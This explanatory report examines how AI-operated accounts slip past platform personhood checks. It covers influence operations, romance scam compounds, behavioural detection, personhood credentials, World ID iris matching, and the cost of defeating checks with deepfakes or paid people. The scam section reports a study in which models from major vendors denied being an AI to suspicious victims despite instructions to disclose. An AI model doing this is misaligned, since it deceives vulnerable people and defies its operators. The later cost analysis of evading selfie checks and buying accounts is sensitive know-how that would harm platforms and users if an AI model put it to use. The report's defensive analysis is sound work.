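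The penalties came later and did not depend on any check. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university's ethics commission had issued the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings important. After the outcry, the university told reporters that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

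### Real staff behind false fronts

Influence campaigns can also hire real people who don't know whom they work for. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora and recruited local staff. OpenAI believes the staff did their research in good faith and didn't know that Russians were behind the center.

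Much of what the center published seems to have been these employees' own original research, and OpenAI's account does not support the idea that they posted AI-written propaganda under their own names. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. They did use it for some forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, a few of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

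Any of the local researchers could have passed every personhood check, and their accounts would not have counted as AI-operated. Their employer's identity was concealed. Requiring a matching ID might have exposed "Mia Clark", the invented person through whom the operators appear to have run the center, but a selfie alone would only have shown that someone was willing to play her.

The same report describes an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. The operation used ChatGPT to improve the articles and the pitches to editors, and to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. The articles had a better chance of reaching readers because editors had accepted them and some of the outlets had large audiences. A check on social media accounts would not have covered articles placed through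 editors.

Other campaigns use real people's names without their involvement. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers listed by the think tank denied any affiliation with it. A face check could help if the think tank had to open accounts with the researchers' names and photos, but it would not stop the think tank from listing their names on a website.

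None of these is a clear case of staff who front AI-written messages. The LinkedIn rentals remain closer.

### Scam compounds and paid chat

Romance scammers have a large supply of faces and a strong reason to automate. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, held between 2022 and 2025, with 145 insiders from scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had done the low-level work, most of them as victims of trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

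The workers send the first messages, build trust over weeks and then pass the victim to a senior colleague, who takes the money. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, largely by following scripts. One survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogue. The 87% figure indicates how much of the division's work AI might take over. The study found that compounds already use language models widely, including for translation, but it does not give the share of messages that AI writes.

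To test whether AI could do the work, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, an AI agent and a human operator, both presented as human. Volunteers trusted the agent more, and ten of them (46%) complied with its request, while four (18%) complied with the human's. The difference is large for such a small group, but the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study and no one was trying to steal their savings.

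Puppeteering includes forcing people to pass checks, and a compound that holds hundreds of workers could make each of them record a selfie. The resulting badge would correctly verify the worker's face but wouldn't reveal the coercion. Compounds now buy identities for $70 to $100 to set up social media profiles, and they use a deepfake or a stand-in for the rare video call. If a platform compared a selfie with the ID, most bought identities would fail. But a check like Facebook's, which doesn't ask for an ID, would let workers verify invented personas with their own faces, as long as the profiles used those faces too. Scammers also move promising victims to encrypted apps early on, so a badge only has to convince victims at the start.

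Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major vendors they tested would deny being an AI if a suspicious victim asked, even when their instructions told them to disclose it. Three popular content filters detected none of the scam conversations. These filters screen for content such as threats and hate speech, which a scammer making small talk doesn't produce, so the result is little evidence of how well a purpose-built detector would work.

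There is much less evidence about paid chat operators, who answer fans' messages in a performer's name. Arntz (2026), in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, warns that personalized replies and voice notes make it increasingly difficult to tell a person from a chatbot, but does not measure how often promoters use AI. If a performer verified her account and then let a chat agency's AI answer, subscribers would see a valid badge for her while exchanging messages with software. Many subscribers might be just as upset to learn that a paid stranger wrote the messages, which a test for AI would not reveal.

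### Detecting AI behind a verified person

Platforms can also watch how an account behaves after it passes a face check. Reddit already looks at how quickly accounts write. But face checks and behavioral evidence each miss some AI-operated accounts, and either can count against honest users.

| What the platform watches | What it could miss | Honest users it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | An agent that copies its owner's style | People who translate or correct posts with AI |
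| Taps and typing | An owner who taps to approve every draft | People who use dictation, eye tracking or a switch |
| Volume and hours | An agent that keeps to a human pace | People who post at night or in long bursts |
| Links between accounts | One owner with one agent | Families and offices that share devices |

Links between accounts are the most promising evidence of puppeteering. The Idena study found its operators through accounts that acted together and sent their money to one place. This works because an operator who wants many accounts has to manage them somehow. It can't detect Ruth, who has only one account and one agent.

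Platforms can also monitor how much each account does. An account that holds 300 conversations at once, day and night, is almost certainly not one person typing. An agent can slow down to avoid notice, but then it reaches fewer people, so monitoring limits what each account can do even when it doesn't identify the agent.

Wording is the least fair guide to whether an account is honest. Suppose Piotr, a bricklayer in Leeds, writes his posts in Polish and has a language model translate them into English. He chooses every argument, but the model writes the English sentences. A scam worker who uses the same model to translate a script may produce very similar prose. A detector that correctly identifies both sets of posts as AI-written does not show which person is honest.

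Evidence from taps and typing has a similar problem. X has warned about accounts that operate without a human tapping on the screen. If the company applied that warning literally, it could flag a woman who can't use her hands and controls her phone by voice or with her eyes, but it would clear the second Ruth, who taps 400 times. Some disabled people also rely on AI to expand a few words into full sentences, which makes their typing and wording look automated.

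An average error rate can hide how often this happens. If 10,000 of a million verified accounts are AI-operated, a monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 9,000 AI-operated accounts and 19,800 honest ones. Fewer than a third of its flags would be correct, even though these invented numbers are favorable to the monitor. If 30,000 of the honest users depend on AI for translation or because of a disability, and the monitor flags 30% of them, they would make up 3% of honest users but 45% of the wrongly flagged accounts. The overall error rate would still be 2%.

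A platform can reduce the harm from mistaken flags by responding gently. It might limit how many strangers a flagged account can message, or ask the owner whether an agent runs the account and offer to label it. Suspension needs stronger evidence, such as more conversation than a person could manage. But a wrongly flagged user has no easy way to clear their name, because another selfie is no evidence that they chose their own arguments.

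## Personhood credentials and iris scans

A personhood credential is meant to limit how many accounts each person can verify, without telling the platform who that person is. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service so that neither the issuer nor the services can trace her from one to another. The credential cannot show that a platform was wrong to flag a user as AI, because it does not record who chose the arguments in the user's posts.

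### One credential, a pseudonym for each service

Suppose a tax office issues the credentials. Ruth proves she is a real taxpayer, and her phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The office adds the public key to a published list and marks her tax number as used, but keeps no record linking the two. If she applies again, the office sees the mark and refuses.

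When Ruth joins a forum, her phone sends it a zero-knowledge proof, which proves one fact and reveals nothing else. This one proves that she holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.

That proof alone would let her open six accounts, since the forum could not tell her second visit from a stranger's first. Her phone therefore also computes a pseudonym:

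pseudonym = hash(private key, name of the service)

A hash always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nobody can practically work backwards from the output. Suppose Ruth's pseudonym at the forum is 7F3A. If she signs up again, her phone can only produce 7F3A again, because the proof also covers this calculation. The forum can refuse her, or count her accounts if it allows three per person. At a dating service she might be C019, and the two companies could compare these pseudonyms without discovering they belong to the same woman. They might still recognize her by her browser or email address, which the credential doesn't hide.

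If Ruth breaks the forum's rules, the forum blocks 7F3A. She cannot rejoin with a new email address, but she keeps her dating account, and the forum never learns her name.

The forum's ban on Ruth lasts only as long as her pseudonym. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular re-authentication, so that a stolen or sold one loses its value. But if Ruth's renewed credential came with a new private key, she would get a new pseudonym, and the ban would lapse. If she loses her phone, the tax office cannot cancel her old key unless it recorded which one was hers, and if it issues another, she may end up with two. An issuer can solve this by keeping more information about her, but that would give her less privacy.

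None of this stops Ruth's agent from running the account after she signs up. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI and have it run a romance scam. They argue that a scammer with one profile does less harm than a scammer with hundreds, and that the service can keep him out once it catches him.

### Several issuers, several accounts

If the forum also accepts credentials from a bank and from a company that scans irises, Ruth can get one from each. Her three credentials have different private keys, so they produce three unrelated pseudonyms, and the forum counts her as three people. In general, the most accounts one person can verify is the number of issuers the platform accepts multiplied by the number of accounts it allows per credential.

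If each person could get one credential from each of three issuers, and each credential allowed one account, someone who wanted 1,000 verified accounts would need at least 334 people. The Zurich team could have run its 13 Reddit accounts with five people.

Adler and colleagues accept this leak deliberately. With a single issuer, anyone who distrusted it or could not meet its requirements would have no alternative, and the issuer could shut a person out of every service that required its credential. They prefer allowing each person a few credentials to allowing only one or an unlimited number. A platform can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers with few members in common, such as two states that each accept only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could also check privately whether another has already used it.

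### What World ID's three tiers establish

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the best-known system of this kind. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, develops it. The system's main device is the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises before World issues a World ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*).

People can now get a World ID without visiting Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three levels of verification: a selfie, a government-issued ID and an iris scan. Each company that uses World ID decides which level to require. The levels support quite different claims:

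| Level | Presence | Match with profile photos | Uniqueness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | As reliable as the liveness test | No | Weak | No |
| Government document | Only if the user also takes a selfie | No | Limited by how many documents a person has | No |
| Orb | Strong on the day of the scan | No | Strong | No |

The selfie level has the same weakness against deepfakes as any other selfie check. Daniel Shorr of Tools for Humanity said it was less robust than the Orb, according to a Computerworld article reposted by longform.social.

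Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option* reports that the document level began with chip passports in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea. A passport chip is hard to forge, but a person with two nationalities may have two passports. World's white paper, in a copy on the WorldDAO site, says that matching different documents to one person produces many errors because people move and get new document numbers. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* says this level gives lower assurance than the Orb.

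World ID does not compare users with their profile photos at any of the levels, because it is meant to hide their identities from the platform. If a platform accepted all three levels but showed the same badge for each, other users could not tell whether someone had visited an Orb or taken a selfie at home.

World's older developer guide, on the Worldcoin documentation site, advised developers to pick the weakest credential that would cost more to cheat than the cheater could gain. A phone-number credential was enough to protect something worth a few cents, but not a $250 promotion. A social platform would find this rule hard to apply, because the same account may be worth nothing to one operator and thousands of dollars to another.

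### How iris codes reveal a duplicate

The Orb takes infrared pictures of both eyes. Software unrolls each iris into a rectangle and measures its texture at many points, turning the results into a string of ones and zeros called an iris code. World's codes have 12,800 bits per eye, according to Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*. Eyelids and lashes hide part of the iris, so the software compares only the bits that are visible in both pictures:

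distance = visible bits that differ ÷ all visible bits

If 10,000 bits are visible in both pictures and 2,000 of them differ, the distance is 0.2. That is typical of two pictures of the same eye from different days, according to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of World's white paper from about 2023. Codes from different eyes agree only by chance, so their distance is close to 0.5, falling to about 0.45 when the software tries several rotations to allow for a tilted head. The system declares a duplicate when the distance is below a threshold set between the same-eye and different-eye values.

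The choice of threshold matters enormously. Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares his predictions with false match rates that NIST measured, in one case over 1.2 trillion comparisons. Daugman invented the iris code, but NIST's measurements were independent and came close to his predictions. The last column below applies them to a newcomer joining a database of 18 million people, about the number who had used an Orb by April 2026:

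| Distance that counts as a match | Measured false match rate, one eye | Expected false matches for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | 1 in 25,000 | 720 |
| Below 0.33 | 1 in 3.4 million | 5 |
| Below 0.30 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.009 |
| Below 0.28 | 1 in 40 billion | 0.0005 |

These thresholds do not transfer directly to World, which uses longer codes, but they show how heavily the false-match rate depends on the threshold chosen. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, correctly warns that at an error rate of one in 100,000, a new applicant's iris would match 10,000 others in India's billion-person identity database. Daugman reports, however, that a stricter threshold can make false matches 10,000 to 100,000 times rarer while less than doubling the number of missed duplicates.

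Using both eyes helps further, but the error rates depend on whether one matching eye is enough to reject an applicant. According to WorldDAO's copy, a leading commercial algorithm misses 4.5% of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in 100 million per eye. Suppose errors in the two eyes are independent. If a match in either eye were enough for rejection, only 0.2% of duplicates would get through, but about 30% of honest newcomers would be rejected in a database of 18 million. If both eyes had to match, almost no honest newcomers would be rejected, but about 9% of duplicates would get through. The white paper concludes that only the second rule works for billions of people. Under that rule, someone might get a second credential, but collecting a hundred would be much harder because each new scan would have to escape a match with all the earlier ones.

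World claims a false match rate of one in 40 trillion. Its published test produced no errors on 2.5 million image pairs, but the images came from only 303 people. Even 2.5 million independent, error-free comparisons between different people would rule out only rates above roughly one in 830,000, so the much lower figure must be an extrapolation. NIST's results make extrapolating from iris codes more credible in general, but they do not cover the Orb's software, and World calls for larger and more diverse datasets in its white paper.

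False matches may be more common in some groups than in others. Daugman explains that irises in people of sub-Saharan African descent tend to have a coarser texture, which produces less random iris codes. His estimates imply that, at the same threshold, the false match rate is nearly 60 times higher in the group with the least random codes than in the group with the most random. The absolute risk can still be tiny if both eyes must match. Issuers should nonetheless publish their rejections by group, because an honest person who falsely matches a stranger has no other irises to enroll with.

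The search for duplicates also fails if the iris is not real. The white paper, on another WorldDAO page, acknowledges that no biometric system is fully immune to presentation attacks. Ford considers a compromised scanner or a corrupt operator a greater danger, because either could enrol invented irises. Like the synthetic face of "Daniel", these would match nobody in the database, so the search would not detect them.

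### Resale and later face checks

Anonymity makes a sold credential hard to trace. If a user sells her private key to a broker, the broker can produce the same proofs she can, and the issuer cannot see where he uses them.

In 2023, World acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud in which people had their eyes scanned but the World ID went to someone else's app. The people were real and had not enrolled before, so the Orb had correctly accepted them. Accusations of resale surfaced again in 2026. World's count includes only the cases it found, and outsiders have little way to count resales of an anonymous credential.

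One countermeasure is to require the person who enrolled to appear again. A press release on Business Wire describes a version for Zoom calls that compares three pictures: the signed image from the person's visit to the Orb, a new selfie with a liveness test, and the video that other participants see. If all three match, the system confirms that the person on the call is the one who enrolled. Unlike Facebook's check, this one has an independent reference picture, taken by the Orb, so a buyer who showed his own face would fail.

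However, the comparison relies on the seller's face, which a buyer might imitate with a deepfake. The Orb inspected the seller carefully on the day of the scan, but every later check is only as reliable as the liveness test on an ordinary phone. A seller who expects more payments can also come back and pass the check for the buyer, as the owners of rented LinkedIn profiles do.

World also wants its IDs to be difficult to share and easy to recover, according to a talk summarized by Dock, a credentials company. Easy recovery should deter buyers, as it may with ordinary accounts, because the seller could reclaim the ID. According to the same talk, any sharing should be deliberate delegation, which gives people an honest way to let software act for them.

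### Agents with permission

Ruth could tell the platform about her agent instead of letting it log in as her. In a typical design, the agent has its own key, and Ruth uses her credential to sign a statement that it may act for her, perhaps only for certain tasks or until a certain date. The statement shows the platform that a real person authorised the agent. If it includes her pseudonym, the platform can also count her agents and ban her if one misbehaves. The statement does not reveal her name or whether she reads what the agent posts.

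Several products now work this way. Biometric Update reports that World announced its Agent Kit in April 2026, and Axios describes tools from Okta and Vercel that confirm a human approved an agent's actions. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World added agent verification to a set of products for banks in October. Approval means more for a bank transfer than for a forum post, because a customer who approves a £500 payment has made the decision that matters, whereas Ruth had barely read the 400 replies she approved over breakfast.

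Adler and colleagues expect honest owners to register their agents even when registration is voluntary, because people will start to distrust agents without a verified person behind them. This argument works for agents that are openly identified as agents. Ruth's agent uses her account and passes as Ruth, so nobody notices a missing registration. Where readers trust humans more than software, she has a reason not to disclose the agent. Delegation therefore helps platforms manage declared agents, but they still need other ways to find undeclared ones.

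Reddit's March 2026 plan similarly separates labelled bots from suspicious unlabelled accounts. But its first checks, such as Face ID, do not limit how many accounts one person can verify.

A personhood credential would suit Reddit's aims better, at least in principle. It would let the site limit how many accounts each person can have without learning anyone's name. It would also make bans harder to evade, which matters on a site where anyone can open a new account in minutes. But if Reddit asked only suspicious accounts for a credential, an operator who avoided suspicion would never reach the limit. To enforce it, Reddit would have to require a credential from every account, or at least from every account used for something worth protecting, such as voting or messaging strangers.

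### Whether AI can break the cryptography

In 2024, Adler and colleagues based their case for personhood credentials on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or get past state-of-the-art cryptography. The claim about cryptography rests on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody knew how to solve efficiently, with or without AI. Nobody has proved that an efficient method is impossible, so a person or an AI system could still find one.

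A faster way to solve one mathematical problem would not necessarily weaken every credential, because different systems rely on different problems. Many of the short zero-knowledge proofs in use today rely on elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Others need only hash functions, which are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Cryptographers have also built systems on lattice problems, which should resist quantum computers. The US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signing data, both use lattices. An attack on lattices would not by itself let anyone forge a credential built on elliptic curves or hash functions.

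The 2024 premise about the limits of AI therefore reflects the attacks known at the time and could stop being true, so an issuer has to keep checking that it still holds for the mathematics its own credentials use.

If the cryptography is broken in the future, an attacker might be able to forge proofs for people who don't exist, and the issuer would then have to replace the system and ask everyone to enrol again. An attacker who could work out private keys from the published list could compute each holder's pseudonym at every service and so link accounts opened years earlier, which replacing the system would not undo. Issuers therefore have good reason to plan for a change of cryptography from the start, and to publish as little as possible that a later attack could exploit.

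### Enrolment under pressure

The people running a scam compound, or a violent partner, could force someone to enrol and then take the credential. To counter this, Ford proposes giving people a moment of enforced privacy when they enrol in person.

One proposal is to hold "pseudonym parties", regular events where people prove that they exist without proving who they are. Everyone gathers in a closed area before a deadline. The doors shut, and people leave one at a time while an organizer scans a single code from each person's phone. The organizers then publish the list of codes, and anyone who watched or filmed the event can check that the number of codes matches the number of people. Events in different cities happen at the same time, so nobody can attend two. Each code serves as a personhood token that expires at the next event. The method needs no documents or biometrics, because it relies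 on each person having only one body.

Research on online voting suggests a way to protect people who are pressured to hand over their credentials. In a private booth, each person receives one real credential and as many identical-looking decoys as they like. Someone under pressure can hand over a decoy, and the system ignores any vote cast with it without revealing that it was a decoy. Vote buyers also have less reason to pay, because they can't tell whether a credential is real.

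This protection relies on nobody seeing whether a secret ballot counted, so it does not carry over well to social platforms, where everyone can see whether an account has a badge. A trafficker who received a decoy would know as soon as he tried to verify a profile with it, and might punish the person who gave it to him. A platform could conceal the decoy by giving the account a badge but less reach, though it would then be showing users a false badge. Quick recovery may help more, because someone who escapes could cancel the stolen credential so that the account could no longer use it.

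*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines personhood credentials from trusted issuers with "relationship credentials", which people give one another as a form of vouching. The issuer's credential establishes that a user is unique, and credentials from colleagues or neighbours give evidence of the user's reputation and real-world dealings. The user can then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they have both kinds of credential without naming anyone.

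The team defines what an ideal, perfectly trusted system would allow, then gives constructions that achieve the same security, including pseudonyms that nobody can link across contexts and resistance to Sybil attacks. This is more rigorous than the promises in a white paper, but it cannot prove that an issuer checked people honestly. Dividing the work in two makes sense because vouching alone is poor at showing uniqueness. Adler and colleagues point out that a person with separate social circles could get vouched for in each. Even if Ruth's neighbours vouched for her, the agent could still use their endorsement.

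### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer's power

To find duplicates, an iris issuer needs some record of everyone who has enrolled. Ford considers such a database a permanent danger, since people cannot change their irises after a leak. World tries to reduce this danger by splitting the data. Bloemen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, describe a system in which three parties each hold numbers that look random on their own. Together, the parties can compute whether a new iris code matches an old one without reconstructing either.

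This used to be too slow to be practical. Their version makes 4.29 billion comparisons per second when each of the three parties has eight high-end graphics processors. Checking both eyes at 31 rotations against 18 million people requires about 1.1 billion comparisons, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. But the protection assumes that the parties follow the rules and do not pool their data. Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* adds that the system would become quite risky if iris scans could be used to steal money.

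Exclusion is a more immediate problem for a social platform. World has 18 million Orb users, about 0.6% as many people as use Facebook. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, so a document-based credential would also exclude many people. Forrester reports that Hong Kong has banned the Orb. A government could also deny credentials to its critics, which would make their posts look less trustworthy.

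Issuers would also gain power over platforms and users. According to Forrester, Tools for Humanity is the only distributor of Orbs for now, although it says it wants others to take over. Torpey found that some of the first financial firms to try World ID for Zoom, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from ordinary customers. According to two reports of the same event in April, people had used their World IDs either 150 million or 450 million times, or 8 or 25 times per person. Adler and colleagues disclose that their paper has ties to both of Altman's companies. Two of its three corresponding authors were at OpenAI, and a Tools for Humanity employee contributed ideas. They say that the paper does not endorse World ID.

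Users seem to want safeguards that conflict with one another. Ide and Sharma, of Pennsylvania State University, interviewed 23 people about personhood credentials. Participants were wary of unknown risks but also suggested periodic biometric checks and expiring credentials to ensure that only the rightful holder uses them. Each extra check makes resale harder but also gives the issuer another chance to collect data or reject an honest person.

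These drawbacks are easiest to justify where the number of accounts matters, as in a vote or a limit on new accounts, and where people can choose among issuers. They are harder to justify when a credential is required just to post, especially since Ruth could meet the requirement and still let her agent do the posting. A strict limit of one credential per person also makes every moderation mistake more serious. Someone whom a platform bans by accident today can usually open another account, but under this limit they would have to win an appeal.

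## What a check adds to the cost of an AI-operated account

A personhood check can keep out AI-operated accounts without detecting them, provided that passing it costs more than the accounts are worth to whoever runs them. The relevant cost is that of keeping one account running for one month:

cost per account-month = c/(pL) + m

Here c is the cost of one attempt at the check, p is the chance that an attempt passes, L is the average life of an account in months, and m is the monthly cost of running the AI. An operator needs 1/p attempts on average to pass once (two if half of all attempts pass), so each pass costs c/p on average. Dividing by L gives the check's monthly cost per account. The operator pays m with or without a check.

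### Synthetic faces and paid people

The prices in this example are invented. Suppose an operator uses synthetic video to pass the check, at $5 an attempt. If half the attempts pass and each account lasts five months, the check adds $5/(0.5 × 5), or $2 per account per month. Another operator pays real people $10 each to record a selfie. If they always pass and the accounts also last five months, the check adds $10/(1 × 5), which is also $2 per account per month.

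If the platform then improves its deepfake detection until only a quarter of synthetic attempts pass, synthetic video adds $4 a month, so the operator who used it switches to hiring people and pays $2 again. Reducing the pass rate p further, even to 0.01, would not raise that operator's cost. Better deepfake detection raises the cost only until hiring a person is cheaper. It would have helped more if each synthetic attempt had cost $1 instead of $5. Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.1 would then have raised the added cost from 40 cents to $2 a month before the operator switched.

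Removing accounts sooner raises the cost whether the operator uses software or people. If accounts lasted one month instead of five, the check would add $10 a month. But five months may be an underestimate. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube channels offered for sale, found that about 85% were still online after 200 days. At that rate of removal, channels would last about 40 months on average, and a $10 pass would cost 25 cents a month. This is only a rough guide, because many of the channels had real audiences and nobody had established that AI ran them. Older evidence also suggests that platforms were slow to act. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (2020), researchers reported 499 accounts to five platforms for confirmed manipulation, and 482 were still active five days later.

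If Ruth passes the check herself and then hands her only account to an agent, the check adds only a minute of her own time (c).

### Charging every month

The longer an account lasts, the less a one-time check adds to its monthly cost. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) argue that any one-time cost becomes negligible if the attacker can keep the identity long enough, so they want the cost to grow with both the number of accounts and the time they stay active. Their definition requires that keeping s accounts active for T periods cost at least sT/A. The unit is what an honest user spends on one account for one period, and A is the honest user's cost divided by the attacker's cost for the same work.

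With monthly re-verification, the operator has to buy one pass per account for each month of use, so L drops out of the formula, which becomes c/p + m. The added cost in both examples rises from $2 to $10. These results are the same whether a failed check closes the account or leads to another attempt, but closing it also sets the operator back because the replacement starts without friends or followers.

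Checks also burden honest users. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of them, and the errors are independent, a genuine user who is checked monthly has about a one in five chance of at least one rejection in a year. An operator whose accounts earn enough will still pay to pass the checks, as Idena's operators did.

Maleki and colleagues propose requiring each account to complete a fresh calculation in every period, before a common deadline, with no human involvement. Extra processors cannot speed up any one calculation, so an operator's processors limit how many accounts it can keep active at once. But this is a poor way to make AI-operated accounts more expensive, because the processor time costs less than one cent per account per month, and an AI-operated account can supply it as easily as Ruth's laptop can.

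### One person, many accounts

The $10 fee was for a person who verified one account. Suppose it costs $9 to get someone to turn up and $1 for each selfie they record. If the platform lets one face verify ten accounts, the checks cost $19 in total, or $1.90 per account, which adds 38 cents a month to the cost of each account over five months. The table shows the added cost per account-month under different platform rules.

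| Rule | Synthetic face | Paid person |
|---|---|---|
| One check, ten accounts per person | $2.00 | $0.38 |
| One check, one account per person | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Monthly check, ten accounts per person | $10.00 | $1.90 |
| Monthly check, one account per person | $10.00 | $10.00 |

An operator can choose the cheaper method in each row. A monthly check with no effective limit on accounts therefore costs the operator slightly less than a single check with a limit of one, and it interrupts honest users far more often. The limit does not change the costs in the synthetic column, because each account can have a new face. It also restricts paid people less if the platform accepts credentials from several issuers.

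*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates what phone verification adds to the cost of an account, using prices published in 2014. A text-message code cost 14 cents and verified one account. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents but could verify at least five accounts, or at most 8.4 cents each. In the paper's model, an honest user buys one code and an attacker buys SIM cards, so raising the price of a code by a cent adds to the honest user's cost without changing the attacker's.

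A limit of three accounts per number works much better. The SIM card then costs 14 cents an account, the same as a code, and the attacker's total for 60 accounts, including email addresses and solved CAPTCHAs, rises from $5.38 to $8.74. Someone who wants a single account pays no more than before. If the SIM card itself costs only 14 cents, the limit has to be one account per number to remove the attacker's advantage. The model also leaves out sharing between services. A person hired to pass one platform's face check could pass three others in the same sitting, which would spread the $9 across four platforms even if each enforced a strict limit.

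A platform that can't search for duplicate faces could make everyone verify at the same time, as Idena did. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) shows that the number of accounts a group can keep active is then at most the number of people in it times the number of tasks each can finish before the deadline. If a selfie takes a minute and the deadline is ten minutes away, one person can verify ten accounts. Without a common deadline, the same person could verify 480 in an eight-hour day. The result assumes that software almost never passes the task, so it would not hold for a selfie test that accepts half of all synthetic videos. A common deadline also seems impractical for Facebook, which has users in every time zone.

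### Repeated attempts

A low acceptance rate gives little protection if attempts are cheap and unlimited. The chance of passing at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the Brno system's 2.8% acceptance rate, 25 independent attempts have about a 51% chance of producing at least one pass. The average cost of a pass is the cost per attempt divided by the acceptance rate. At $5 an attempt, that would be about $179, so hiring a person for $10 would be cheaper. Software would be cheaper at ten cents an attempt, when the average pass would cost about $3.57.

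Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the detector always misses the tool used by 2.8% of attackers and always catches the tools used by the rest. The average acceptance rate is still 2.8%, but an attacker who fails once will fail all 25 times, so only 2.8% get through. Most real cases should fall between 2.8% and 51%. Firc and colleagues found that detection varied with both the face-swap tool and the gesture, so an attacker who keeps the same tool repeats some weaknesses, while new gestures change others. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 51%.

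Anton Dek, who studies the trade in fake accounts, says in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that some platforms ban an internet address after a failed registration. The operator then has to pay for a new address as well as another attempt.

If each attempt has a 2.8% chance of passing and a platform allows three attempts per account, each account has about an 8% chance of passing, assuming the attempts are independent. An operator would need to open about 12 accounts for each one that passed. The limit therefore adds about $1.20 to the cost of a pass if opening an account costs ten cents, and about $110 if it costs $9. An attempt limit works best when new accounts are expensive, or when the platform can recognize the same attacker behind a new account.

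Errors also tend to cluster among honest users. Someone whose face the software handles badly may fail every time, whereas if every genuine attempt had an independent 2% chance of rejection, only eight people in a million would fail three times in a row. A platform that strictly limits attempts therefore needs another way to verify people the software repeatedly rejects.

### What accounts and identities sell for

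The best price data cover text-message checks. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to verify a fake account with a phone number on more than 500 platforms. The index's *Methodology* explains that software collects prices and stock from the vendors' feeds, and that the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. These are asking prices and do not show how many verifications anyone bought.

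In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in the UK. The researchers attribute the high prices to SIM costs and photo ID rules. On most social platforms, an operator can avoid them by registering an account in a country where the price is low and using it to post about a country where the price is high. A selfie check would probably have the same weakness, because the operator could pay someone to record the selfie wherever wages are lowest.

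A cheap verification may not work. When researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. If a vendor charged eight cents for every attempt, including failures, each success would cost 38 cents at the lower rate and about nine cents at the higher one. A $10 selfie would cost more than 25 times as much in either case.

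Prices for whole accounts vary much more, and almost all of them come from advertisements:

| Item | Price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for X or Instagram, year to July 2025 | $0.10 on average | Asking |
| TikTok account in one WhatsApp group, to January 2026 | $0.95 to $235 | Asking |
| X account, August 2026 | $9 new, $20 aged | Asking |
| Identity pack with ID scan and selfie, December 2025 | $20 to $100 | Asking |
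| Verified cryptocurrency account, December 2025 | $200 to $400 | Asking |
| Account on the marketplace Fameswap, 2025 study | $731 on average | Completed sale |

The TikTok prices come from *How much does a TikTok account cost?* (2026), in which Mantzarlis counted more than 2,000 accounts on offer but could not verify how many sold. DomainTools found the X prices in a single shop. Only *Chameleon Channels* reports completed sales. It found 1,590 with a disclosed amount, and their average of $731 was far below the average asking price of $5,400. Sellers may ask too much, but the researchers suspect the sales they could see were of smaller, cheaper channels. Neither average measures what passing a check is worth, because buyers were also paying for an audience.

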